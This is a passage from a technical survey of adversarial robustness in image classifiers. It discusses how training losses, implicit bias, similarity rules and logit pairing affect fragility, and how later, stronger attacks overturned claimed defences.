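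2. The weights start very small, so the output is close to zero on every input. The logistic loss then has nearly the same derivative at every point, and all the points that activate a neuron influence it equally.
3. For a neuron that contributes positively to the output, each update adds a multiple of the active plus points to its weights and subtracts a multiple of the active minus points. The weights grow along all the plus centres at once.
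4. If the network lags behind on one cluster, the loss there stays higher and its points have more influence, so that cluster catches up.
5. Every positive neuron ends up with weights close to a multiple of $\sum_{j\in +}\mu_j/d$, the sum of the plus centres. Every negative neuron does the same with the minus centres.

The network now behaves almost like one with only two neurons. This is enough for nearly perfect clean accuracy, because a point near any plus centre activates the plus neurons much more than the minus neurons. But the output depends on all $k$ centre directions at once, so an attacker can use all of them.

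Take $d=3072$ and $k=10$, with five clusters in each class, and scale the network so that its output at $\mu_1$, a plus centre, is 1. The attacker subtracts a fraction $t$ of every plus centre and adds a fraction $t$ of every minus centre. Each of the ten changes lowers the output by $t$, so the output reaches zero at $t=1/10$. Because the centres are at right angles, the length of the perturbation is

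$$\tfrac{1}{10}\sqrt{10\,d} = \sqrt{d/10} \approx 17.5.$$

The general formula is $\sqrt{d/k}$. A network with a separate neuron for each cluster can withstand perturbations of order $\sqrt d$, which is about 55 here, ignoring constants. (The actual limit is somewhat lower, because two centres are only $\sqrt{2d}\approx 78$ apart, so no classifier can protect both of them beyond about 39.) Averaging therefore reduces the perturbation a network can withstand by a factor of order $\sqrt k$, which grows with the number of clusters that share a label.

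Li and colleagues then changed the labels, training a similar network to predict which of the $k$ clusters a point came from. To get a two-class classifier, they compared the total probability of the plus clusters with that of the minus clusters. A neuron that responds to several clusters now raises the loss, because it adds to the score of one cluster on points from another. They prove that each neuron aligns with a single centre and that the two-class classifier is robust to perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. The loss is still cross-entropy on clean inputs, so in this setting more informative labels alone can remove the fragility.

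Even with the finer labels, a fragile network can reach almost no loss. The same paper constructs one that fits the cluster labels but still fails under perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$. Each neuron's weights are its own cluster's centre plus the sum of all the centres in its class. So the robust result depends on the path that gradient descent takes from small weights.

For a test on photographs, the experimenters merged the first five CIFAR-10 classes into one class and the last five into another. They trained one ResNet-18 on only these two labels and a second on the original ten, then combined the second network's logits into a two-way answer. The network trained on ten labels had higher accuracy under PGD as the ℓ2 budget grew, and the same comparison on handwritten digits, sorted into odd and even, gave the same result. PGD was the only attack, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.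 Training on ten labels is also not enough to make a network robust, because the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with 0% robust accuracy at 8/255 were trained on all ten.

### How much real fragility this explains

The theorems cover two-layer networks and artificial clusters at right angles. The proof of feature averaging also requires the dimension to grow at least as fast as $k^{10}$, or roughly ten billion dimensions for ten clusters. This is probably much stricter than necessary, since a simulation with $d=3072$ and $k=10$ produced the predicted averages. A similar pattern appeared when Li and colleagues retrained only the last layers of a CIFAR-10 network on the two merged classes.

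A more serious limit is that the predicted perturbation is large relative to the input. In the worked example, a typical input has length $\sqrt{2d}\approx78$, including noise, so a perturbation of 17.5 is 22% of the input's length. On CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 defeats ordinary networks completely, yet it is less than 2% of the length of a uniform mid-grey image. The formula $\sqrt{d/k}$ would give a fraction that small only if the data had around 1,500 clusters. Photographs may well contain that many distinct patterns, but the theorems don't provide a way to count them, and their assumptions fail for that many clusters in 3,072 dimensions.

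Feature averaging can therefore be treated as a proven mechanism, but how much it contributes to the fragility of real networks is unknown. It adds to the explanation by Ilyas and colleagues, in which the individual patterns are fragile, by showing that fragility can also come from combining patterns that are each robust. Li and colleagues conjecture that deep networks also merge many robust local features into one fragile feature, but in more complicated ways.

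### Changing the neuron changes the bias

Implicit bias can also favour robustness. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, keep the clustered data and the loss but replace the ReLU neuron with

$$\frac{\max(0,\,w\cdot x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}.$$

Setting $p=1$ gives the usual neuron. For inputs of length one, a larger $p$ multiplies the usual output by $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between the input and the weights, so the neuron responds weakly to inputs that point in a different direction from its weights.

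This changes the early phase of training, when the weights are small and mainly change direction. Each cluster centre that activates a neuron pulls it with a strength proportional to $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between them. Suppose a neuron has a cosine of 0.6 with one plus centre and 0.3 with another. With $p=1$, both centres pull equally hard, and the neuron moves towards their average. With $p=3$, the nearer centre pulls four times as hard, so the neuron turns towards it and the imbalance grows.

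As the averaging argument predicts, the averaging classifier is the more fragile of the two. With centres of length one, it can fail when an input moves a distance of about $1/\sqrt k$, or 0.32 for ten clusters, while the classifier with one direction per cluster tolerates almost 0.71. Min and Vidal prove these distances for the two ideal classifiers, and they prove the difference in early alignment for training data that consist of the exact centres. They conjectured, with support from simulations, that full training reaches the ideal classifiers. Li and colleagues later proved this for ordinary ReLU neurons in networks with fixed output weights.

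The evidence on real data comes from shallow networks. When the task was to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, robust accuracy against the self-adjusting version of PGD used in AutoAttack rose with $p$, and clean accuracy rose slightly too. However, the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the gain. The ordinary ten-digit task and a task using features from a frozen ImageNet network gave similar results. The same loss on the same images can therefore lead to more or less fragile networks, depending on the architecture, but it is still unknown how much of this would carry over to a deep network trained from scratch on photographs.

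### Training on differences between classes

The linear case above looked harmless only because the classifier had no constant term. *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, by Nar, Ocal and colleagues, adds a constant $b$ and shows that gradient descent may then miss the widest margin. Gradient descent treats $b$ as one more weight, so it approaches the solution with the smallest $\|w\|^2+b^2$, whereas the widest margin requires the smallest $\|w\|^2$ alone.

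With one plus point at $(11,1)$ and one minus point at $(9,1)$, the best boundary is the vertical line $x_1=10$, which is at distance 1 from both points. Its parameters are $w=(1,0)$ and $b=-10$, and the large constant gives $(w,b)$ a large norm. The solution $w=(1,-5)$, $b=-5$ has a smaller norm and also gives outputs of 1 and −1, but it replaces part of the constant with a weight on the second coordinate, which is the same for both points. This reduces the margin from 1 to $1/\sqrt{26}$, about 0.2. An attacker can now bring the plus point to the boundary by raising its second coordinate from 1 to 1.2, although that coordinate contains no information about the class.

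The theorem generalises this. Suppose the training points of both classes lie in a flat subspace, so that along certain perpendicular directions every point has the same coordinates $\Delta_1, \Delta_2, \dots$ If $\gamma$ is the best possible margin and $B$ is the constant that training reaches, scaled so that the closest outputs of the two classes differ by 2, then

$$\text{margin} \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/\gamma^2 + B^2\sum_k \Delta_k^2}}.$$

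In the example, $\gamma=1$, $B=-5$ and $\Delta=1$, so the margin is exactly $1/\sqrt{26}$. How much the margin shrinks depends on the data, because $B$ also changes with the shared coordinates. If the second coordinate of both points were 10, the margin would be about 0.7.

The theorem matters for deep networks because their last layer is a linear classifier whose inputs, the representations, often lie close to such a subspace. In a network trained to distinguish CIFAR-10 planes from horses, the representations occupied two dimensions after gradient descent with momentum. With another common optimiser, or with normalisation layers, 20 of the 84 dimensions accounted for almost all the variation.

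The proposed remedy, differential training, computes the loss on pairs of points from opposite classes. For plus points $x_i$ and minus points $y_j$, a linear classifier minimises

$$\sum_{i,j}\log\big(1+e^{-w\cdot(x_i-y_j)}\big).$$

Any coordinate with the same value in both classes cancels in the subtraction. In the example, the difference is $(2,0)$, so every update changes only the first coordinate of $w$. Nar and colleagues prove that the direction of $w$ converges to the one with the widest margin, and the constant can then be set separately.

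The obvious extension to a deep network replaces each point with its representation, $\phi(x_i)$ or $\phi(y_j)$, and trains the encoder $\phi$ along with $w$. **This version failed to give a large margin in the input space.** The loss separates the two classes in the representation space, but it does not control the encoder's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the encoder can stretch a change in the input. If that constant is 1,000, the margin bound guarantees an input margin of only 0.001 for a representation at distance 1 from the boundary. Similarity objectives in general have the same problem, because a loss on pairs of clean images can arrange their representations perfectly without limiting how far a representation moves when an image changes slightly.

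Nar and colleagues therefore switched to a squared loss on the same pairs,

$$\sum_{i,j}\big(w\cdot\phi(x_i)-w\cdot\phi(y_j)-1\big)^2,$$

which aims for a gap of exactly 1 between the classes. As a partial explanation for why it should work better, they cite earlier work suggesting that gradient descent on squared error tends to find functions with smaller Lipschitz constants. The loss still contains no term for that constant, so any benefit would again come from implicit bias.

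On planes and horses, this network had 94.65% clean accuracy, compared with 93.65% for the cross-entropy network. PGD failed against it on most images at perturbation sizes that succeeded against the cross-entropy network. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, also did much worse against it.

There is good reason to doubt that these attacks were strong enough. Both rely on gradients, and the tests included neither a gradient-free search nor an attack designed for the new loss. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, squared error on single images also appeared more robust under PGD, but AutoAttack removed most of that advantage. The accuracy under attack was also nearly the same on training and test images, which Nar and colleagues took as a sign that the robustness generalises. Such a small difference is unusual, however, as Yang and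 colleagues measured a gap of about fifty points between training and test accuracy after adversarial training. An attack that fails for technical reasons would fail equally on both sets. The experiment shows that differential training made adversarial examples harder for two standard attacks to find, which is a weaker result than showing that it increased the input margin.

### Packing representations more tightly

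Pang and colleagues also looked for the cause in the representation space, but focused on density, the number of training points per unit of volume. Robust classification seems to need more data than ordinary classification, and they reasoned that packing the representations of each class closely together would give the model enough neighbours around each point to learn from. They argued that softmax cross-entropy scatters the points instead.

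The paper's theorem supports a weaker claim. It covers a family of losses in which each class has its own centre and scale, and the logits depend on the squared distance to the centre. When the correct class has a smaller scale than the closest competing class, points with lower loss lie further out, and the density falls towards zero as the loss decreases. The theorem does not apply to ordinary cross-entropy, the special case in which all the scales are equal. For that case, the paper concludes only that the loss gives no explicit guidance on density.

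The alternative is the Max-Mahalanobis center loss,

$$L(x,y)=\tfrac12\|\phi(x)-\mu_y\|^2,$$

where $\mu_y$ is a target point for class $y$. The targets all have the same length, and an algorithm fixes them before training so that the smallest angle between any two is as large as possible. For ten classes that angle is about 96 degrees. The network assigns an image to the class with the nearest target. In effect this is squared error with well-spaced targets, and it does not limit the encoder's slope either.

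In tests with attacks adapted to the new loss, the CIFAR-10 network kept 24.8% accuracy under 50-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 3.6% for cross-entropy, and clean accuracy was almost the same. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) later reduced accuracy to below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031, slightly less than 8/255. It found that the largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200, which makes the usual attack loss very hard to optimise. It therefore replaced that loss with the squared distance between the image's representation and a wrong class's target, and tried every wrong class in turn. Pang and colleagues had used essentially the same distance in their own targeted attack and measured 26.6% accuracy, so even an attack with the right objective can miss most adversarial examples if the search is not thorough.

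AutoAttack gave the same result without any tailoring. In Croce and Hein's evaluation, the network kept 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy version of PGD but fell to 0.00% against the version based on the logit ratio. Both versions use gradients and set their step sizes automatically in the same way, so almost all of the apparent robustness came from the attacker's choice of loss.

Combining the new loss with adversarial training gave 43.48% accuracy under AutoAttack and 80.89% on clean images. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which used cross-entropy, had 44.04% and 87.14%. The two networks have different architectures, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that denser representations added robustness beyond what adversarial training provides.

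## Which inputs should count as similar

The center loss of Pang and colleagues pulls every image of a class towards the same target point, so in effect it treats two images as similar when they have the same label. Every similarity objective needs some rule for choosing its pairs. The first three rules below are practical substitutes for the fourth, human judgment, because nobody can ask people about every pair that a training run uses.

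| Rule | Two images count as similar if | A pair the rule gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel norm | the difference between them is within the perturbation budget | A handwritten 3 and a copy with 20 changed pixels that people read as a 5 |
| Augmentation | both are random crops, rotations or recolourings of one photograph | A crop of a whole car and a crop of only its wheel |
| Label | the dataset gives them the same label | Two photographs of a car, one labelled "car" and the other "wheel" |
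| Human judgement | people would give the same answer for both | Two spider species that ImageNet separates but most people cannot |

Pixel distance is easy to compute but a poor guide to content. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made two altered copies of an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. In one copy a pineapple replaces the bird, and in the other faint random noise covers the picture. Both are at an ℓ2 distance of 19 from the original, so any distance threshold that counts the noisy copy as similar also counts the pineapple copy as similar. A better distance would place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. But building such a distance is as hard as the classification task, because a program could use it to classify any image perfectly by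 picking the nearest of one labelled example per class.

Augmentations can change what a picture shows, and whether the change matters depends on the task. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) studied random crops that keep as little as 8% of an ImageNet photograph. Some crops of cars look like typical wheel photographs, and a network trained on them starts to label wheels as cars. *Object-aware Cropping for Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) found that pairs of random crops work poorly on some other photo collections. Replacing them with a crop around a likely object and a wider crop of the same spot raised mean average precision, a standard accuracy measure, by 8.8% on one collection.

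*Feature Dropout* (2022) points out that many training programs shift the hue of images at random, although hue helps identify bird species. Converting every image to greyscale would make a network ignore hue completely, but few people do this because many tasks need colour.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, measured how much information an encoder can lose when rotated copies of a photograph count as similar. They trained an encoder to give matching representations to altered copies of the same photograph, then froze it and trained a linear classifier to tell which of four orientations a picture was in. The classifier's accuracy fell from 61.1% to 43.3% when rotation was added to the alterations. Accuracy at recognising objects also fell slightly, from 81.0% to 79.4%.

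Labels come from people, but a single label often doesn't cover everything in an image. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a finding that nearly 20% of ImageNet validation images contain objects from several classes. When they accepted any correct label, the accuracy lost to heavy cropping in the 50 worst-hit classes shrank from 5 percentage points to 1. A more important limitation for robustness is that the label rule applies only to images someone has labelled, and nobody has labelled the perturbed copies. Adversarial training gives each copy the label of its original, so it still relies on the norm rule to decide which inputs are similar.

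### Invariance and the constant function

A function $g$ is invariant under a similarity rule if $g(x)=g(x')$ for every pair $(x, x')$ that the rule counts as similar. $g$ may be the representation, the logits or the predicted class. Equal logits guarantee the same predicted class, but images with the same predicted class can have very different logits.

A simple penalty for breaking invariance is the average squared difference over $n$ pairs:

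$$D = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \|g(x_i)-g(x_i')\|^2.$$

A function that gives the same output for every input has a penalty of exactly zero under all four rules, the lowest possible. For example, a classifier that labels every image "cat" has 10% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy is also 10% at any perturbation budget, because no perturbation changes its output. That is higher than the 0% of an ordinary network at 8/255, although the classifier is useless. When an encoder gives every image the same vector, researchers call it collapse. The layers after the encoder then have no information to distinguish the images.

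A similarity objective therefore needs a second term that keeps some inputs apart. With labelled images, cross-entropy can do this, and the total loss becomes cross-entropy plus $\lambda D$, where the number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The weight has to be moderate. On ten equally common classes, the lowest cross-entropy a constant function can reach is $\log 10$, about 2.30. A network with a cross-entropy of 0.2 and a penalty of 0.5 has a total loss of $0.2+0.5\lambda$, so the constant function has the lower loss once $\lambda$ exceeds about 4.2. (Contrastive losses push negative pairs apart instead, which requires no labels.)

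### Ignoring changes that matter

A network that avoids collapse can still be invariant to changes that alter the true class. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed the extent of this invariance after ordinary training. They built an ImageNet classifier that discards no information. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers, uses the first 1,000 as logits, and can recover the image's pixels from the full list. Its error rate was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of a standard ResNet-18.

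In one experiment, a test image was made by combining the logits of one photograph with the remaining output values of another and running an invertible network backwards. The result looked like the second photograph but had exactly the logits of the first. This method could pair almost any image content with any set of logits. For an ordinary ResNet-152, a gradient search produced images that looked like one photograph but had approximately the logits of another.

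Jacobsen and colleagues partly blame cross-entropy. The loss rewards logits that predict the label, but once a few features predict it well, there is no incentive to use the other relevant ones. They tested this on handwritten digits by adding a single pixel whose position revealed the class, then removing it at test time. A ResNet's error rate rose from 0% with the pixel to 73.8% without it, even though the digit was still visible.

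Their remedy trains a second classifier to predict the label from the numbers that are not logits, and trains the network to make that classifier fail. This pushes information about the class into the logits. With the pixel removed, the invertible network's error rate was 57.1% after cross-entropy training and 34.7% with the remedy. A network trained with cross-entropy on clean images can therefore ignore changes that matter, as well as react to changes that do not.

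Adversarial training does not repair the second fault for large changes. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) changed CIFAR-10 images by an ℓ2 distance of about 16, which is 32 times the usual budget, in ways chosen to keep a network's answer fixed. The network still gave every image its original label with almost full confidence, but a separately trained network recognised only 48.5% of them. Adversarially trained networks were just as easy to fool this way. The separately trained network is only a stand-in for human viewers, and the test with people had just five participants.

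Training for invariance can also create the fault, and the usual tests may miss it. In *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, Dong and Qin (2026) had a network find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a graph. A program can compute the true answer to this task after any change to the graph. Attaching an extra piece by one link never changes which original links belong to the answer, but attaching it by two links can.

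Training the network to ignore one-link attachments reduced the share of cases where they wrongly changed its answer from 2.91% to between 0.52% and 2.02%, depending on the objective. But it also made the network respond less often to two-link attachments that did change the correct answer, from 97.6% of cases to 66.0–79.0%. On small graphs, accuracy without attachments and the response to changed link costs hardly moved, so only a test with attachments revealed the loss. Running the network separately on each self-contained block of the graph avoided this trade-off, removing the wrong changes while keeping the correct responses.

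### Why too large a budget forces errors

With a norm budget on images, the trade-off can be unavoidable. Tramèr and colleagues define $\varepsilon^*(x)$ as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the true class of $x$, as people would judge it. If a model gives one answer everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, and $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, then that region contains images from more than one class, and the model must misclassify some of them. A smaller budget avoids this error, but the model can then fail on harmless changes larger than the budget, such as the noise in the goldfinch image.

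The earlier one-dimensional example, with training points at −1 and +1, shows why the training data may not reveal the problem. Suppose people would label every input below 0.8 as minus. The line $10x$ then misclassifies every input between 0 and 0.8, despite its wide margins. The true class changes only 0.2 from the plus point, but there are no training points between −1 and +1 to show this.

Tramèr and colleagues looked for such inputs by altering 100 MNIST test digits. For each digit, a program found the closest training digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and changed the original towards it within the budget. One team member also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then classified a mix of altered and unaltered digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

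| ℓ∞ budget | Program changed the label people gave | Hand editing changed it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

When digits were altered by up to 0.3 so that people read them as a new class, an ordinary network's label matched the human label 33% of the time. A network adversarially trained with the same limit never matched it, and larger training limits generally reduced agreement. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* by Jacobsen (2019) had already reported that norm-robust classifiers are more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones.

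The clearest case is a model proven to give at least 87% of test digits their original label under every change up to 0.4. It agreed with people on 63% of the digits altered by the program and only 12% of those edited by hand. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label is still right after the change.

Yang and colleagues measured a wide separation between the classes in MNIST, which made a budget of 0.3 seem safe. But the dataset contains neat, centred digits and few of the shapes in between.

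An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 lets each pixel value change by about 77 levels out of 255, far more than the 8 levels usual for CIFAR-10. Even at 8 levels, some altered images should not count as similar to their originals. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) collected the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled a network with 73.71% robust accuracy. Using the answers of three team members and GPT-4, they judged that 727 of the altered images no longer fitted their labels. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same answer, which differed from the original label.

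If people classify all the remaining test images correctly, their accuracy on the attacked test set is about 90%. This figure is rough because the raters were few, belonged to the research team, and misread some of the unaltered images. It still suggests that 100% robust accuracy at 8/255 is the wrong target, because a network could reach it only by giving some images labels that people reject.

### Where people and robust models agree

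The altered images in that study came from attacks on a very robust network, and this seems to matter. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared perturbations crafted on an ordinary ResNet-50 with those crafted on adversarially trained versions. The study used nine broad animal categories, such as dog, bird and crab, because most people do not know ImageNet's finer classes. Online participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose a category.

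At an ℓ2 budget of 30, perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. With perturbations from a network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers differed from the original category. When the attack targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

A perturbation budget of 30 allows every pixel value to shift by about 20 levels. Such changes are visible, but 30 is far below the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet photographs. Random noise of the same size does not disrupt human recognition. The robust network had evidently learned some of the directions of change that alter what a picture means to people. The match was only partial, because it typically took about twice as large a perturbation to affect people as to affect a second network of the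 same type.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* took this result as a clue that better training may eventually remove adversarial examples. A later experiment gives a less favourable picture of how closely robust models match people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four ImageNet classifiers with adversarial training at 4/255. The procedure was as follows:

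1. Choose two of the four classifiers and two classes, such as lion and race car.
2. Search the inputs of an image generator for a picture that one classifier confidently assigns to the first class and the other to the second.
3. Repeat this for all six pairs of classifiers and 56 ordered pairs of classes, keeping three pictures each time, which gives 1,008 pictures.
4. Ask ten people per picture, out of 60 participants, which of the two classes fits better.

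Each of the four classifiers predicted people's choices 48.6–51.3% of the time on pictures built to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority answer of the other participants predicted them 85.0–86.8% of the time. The classifiers' scores had to average 50%, because every answer agrees with exactly one of the two classifiers that disagree, but none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. A simulation by Reznik and colleagues suggests that a classifier that shared people's categories would have scored about 86% on the pictures built to make it disagree with another classifier, and that the others would have scored less.

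Both findings can hold because the two experiments sample different pictures. Suppose pictures lie on a line, and people separate two classes at 0, one robust model at 0.3 and another at −0.3. Moving a picture from 1 to −1 changes people's answers and both models' answers, as in the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues. A search for pictures the models disagree on can return only points between −0.3 and 0.3. If these points are evenly spread, people side with each model half the time, even though both models match people everywhere else.

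The mismatch also appeared when Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust classifiers that had played no part in making the pictures. On average, these classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were unusual because each had to make two robust models disagree, so the gap on ordinary photographs may be smaller. Adversarial training constrains a network only within a small distance of its training photographs, and the generator's pictures were not limited to that distance. Among the 17 classifiers, those with higher accuracy under PGD did not agree with people measurably more often.

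## Matching the logits of an image and its perturbed copy

One direct way to make similar images give similar outputs is to add a penalty to cross-entropy for any difference between the network's outputs on a training image and a slightly altered copy. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2016) used this method to address ordinary image changes, not deliberate attacks. Compressing, shrinking or cropping a photograph could change a network's output considerably, even though the two versions looked the same to people. For two nearly identical video frames, one network gave "fox" probabilities of 27% and 63%.

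Stability training pairs each image $x$ with a copy $x'$ that has random Gaussian noise on every pixel value, and minimises

$$L_0(x) + \alpha\, D\big(f(x), f(x')\big).$$

Here $L_0$ is the usual training loss, $f$ is the network's output, $D$ is a distance between outputs, and $\alpha$ weights the penalty. For classifiers, $D$ is the cross-entropy between the two predicted distributions, $-\sum_j p_j(x)\log p_j(x')$. The noisy copy appears only in the penalty, so the network is trained to match its output to the original's but not to fit a label for it. Zheng and colleagues chose this design because using noisy copies as ordinary training examples hurt performance. In ranking similar images, training on copies with noise of standard deviation 0.2 cut the score from 7,312 to 5,065, whereas stability training raised it slightly, to 7,368.

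Stability training raised accuracy on heavily compressed ImageNet photographs from 61.1% to 67.9%, and accuracy on the originals stayed at about 78%. Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019) later tested the method on more kinds of distortion, including adversarial examples, in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*. For specific transformations, it did at least as well as adding distorted copies to the training set, and it helped more consistently with distortions absent from training.

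### Why random noise is a weak stand-in for an attacker

Suppose the boundary between two classes is flat near an image and lies at distance $r$. Only the part of a perturbation that points straight at the boundary moves the image closer to it. In $d$ dimensions, that part is typically about $1/\sqrt d$ of the length of a random perturbation, so random noise has to be about $\sqrt d\, r$ long to reach the boundary. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved this for linear classifiers and for curved boundaries that do not bend too sharply. For a CIFAR-10 image, $\sqrt d$ is about 55. An attacker who can search for the best direction within a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change only about $10r$ long.

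Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, bounded the probability that noise succeeds. If the noise comes from a ball of radius $R$ around the image, and the boundary is flat, the probability of landing on the other side is at most

$$\tfrac12\Big(1-\frac{r^2}{R^2}\Big)^{d/2}.$$

For $d=3072$ and noise up to five times the smallest adversarial perturbation, this is about $3\times10^{-28}$. Random noise changes the class more often in trained networks. Sutton and colleagues trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and tried 2,000 random perturbations on each test image that had an adversarial example. At least one random perturbation changed the class for 2.6% of these images when the noise was five times the size of the adversarial perturbation, and for 41% when it was ten times the size. The flat model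 predicts almost none in either case. On ImageNet, an attack on a ResNet-50 succeeded for 94.2% of images, but random noise up to ten times larger than the adversarial perturbation changed the class for only 2.5% of those.

A network can therefore have a very small penalty on noisy pairs and still fail under attack. In these experiments, adding noise during training hardly reduced the share of CIFAR-10 images vulnerable to attack, and it lowered accuracy considerably. Noise can also make adversarial training less effective. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained networks adversarially on CIFAR-10 and added a penalty on the logit distance between an image and a noisy copy. Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack fell from 51.0% to 46.1% with Gaussian noise and to 40.6% with much larger uniform noise, though both kinds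 of noise helped against types of attack not used in training.

### Adversarial logit pairing

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) replaced the noisy copy with one crafted by PGD, to address a gap in adversarial training. When the network trains on an altered photograph of a cat, the loss is low as long as the answer is "cat". The loss does not compare the altered copy with its original, so the network gets no signal that the copy is closer to that original than to any other picture of a cat.

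Their method adds that signal. For a batch of $m$ images $x_i$ with perturbed copies $\tilde x_i$, it minimises

$$J + \lambda\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \|z(x_i)-z(\tilde x_i)\|^2,$$

where $z$ is the vector of logits, $\lambda$ is the weight of the pairing term, and $J$ is the adversarial training loss. In their version, $J$ is the cross-entropy on a mixture of clean and perturbed images.

A two-class example shows how much the extra term can matter. Suppose the clean image has logits (10, 0) and the perturbed copy has (3, 0), with the correct class first. Both are classified correctly, so the attack has failed. Cross-entropy is about 0.00005 for the clean image and 0.049 for the copy, so it can't fall much further, but the squared distance between the logits is 49. The table compares these starting logits with three ways of reducing the penalty.

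| Clean logits | Perturbed logits | Sum of the two cross-entropies | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | (3, 0) | 0.049 | 49 |
| (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 0.0001 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 0.097 | 0 |
| (5, 0) | (1.5, 0) | 0.208 | 12.25 |

The penalty is meant to raise the copy's logits to match the original's. Lowering the original's logits to match the copy's also removes the penalty, and it raises cross-entropy by only 0.049. Halving all the logits cuts the penalty by three quarters without changing any predicted class.

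Keeping the logits of an image and its perturbed copy close helps preserve the predicted class. If the logit vector moves by a distance $D$, the gap between any two logits changes by at most $\sqrt2\,D$. An image with logits (10, 0) therefore keeps its class as long as its logits move by less than $10/\sqrt2$, or about 7.07. If that limit holds for every perturbation within the budget, the image has no adversarial example. The pairing loss, however, measures the distance only for the one perturbed copy that PGD found when searching for a higher cross-entropy, so a small loss does not guarantee that the logits stay close under other perturbations.

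### Pairing unrelated images and shrinking the logits

As a control, Kannan and colleagues also paired clean training images at random, a method called clean logit pairing. Most of these pairs come from different classes, so the method can pull the logits of a cat image towards those of a truck image. Surprisingly, the networks trained this way scored well against PGD attacks.

Two images from different classes can both be classified correctly and have close logits only if the logits are small. For example, if their logits are $(a, 0)$ and $(0, a)$, the squared distance between them is $2a^2$, which falls as $a$ shrinks. Kannan and colleagues therefore tried penalising the size of the logits directly, $\|z(x)\|^2$, without using pairs, and called this logit squeezing.

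On MNIST, squeezing gave 86.4% accuracy under PGD, against 93.2% for adversarial training. On SVHN, clean pairing gave 39.1%, against 44.4% for adversarial training. Neither method generates adversarial examples during training, so both take about as much compute as ordinary training. The best results also relied on adding Gaussian noise to the training images, and on MNIST that noise alone gave about 25% accuracy under PGD.

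These scores should have raised suspicion, because a network can reduce a penalty on logit size just by rescaling its logits, which does not make it more robust. The penalty could still have led training to a more robust function, but confirming that required a stronger test than PGD with standard settings.

### The ImageNet claim and the first re-test

On ImageNet, earlier defences had almost completely failed against attacks with many steps. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, adversarial logit pairing kept 27.9% accuracy, compared with 3.9% for Kannan and colleagues' own run of adversarial training and 0.7% for ordinary training. The attacks took at most ten steps and were targeted, meaning that each was designed to produce a particular wrong label.

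Within months, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested a network that Kannan and colleagues had published with their code. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default 20 to 100 significantly reduced its accuracy. With up to 1,000 steps at the same budget, the network classified 0.6% of images correctly, and the attack produced the chosen wrong label 98.6% of the time. When any wrong label counted as a success, accuracy fell to 0.1%. An ordinary network was about as fragile at this budget, although the attack needed more steps against the paired network.

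Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence but said that the figures in their paper came from different models, which they had not released. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that the tested network had trained with cross-entropy on clean images only, and its perturbed copies appeared only in the pairing term. Kannan and colleagues had mainly recommended adding pairing to adversarial training. The re-test therefore decisively refuted the claim that the published network was robust, but it left open whether pairing adds any robustness to adversarial training.

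The dispute also shows why the tested model should be public. Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to release the exact network that produced their results, because comparisons with the paper are unreliable if they use a different one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Athalye all co-wrote that advice.

### A wider re-test

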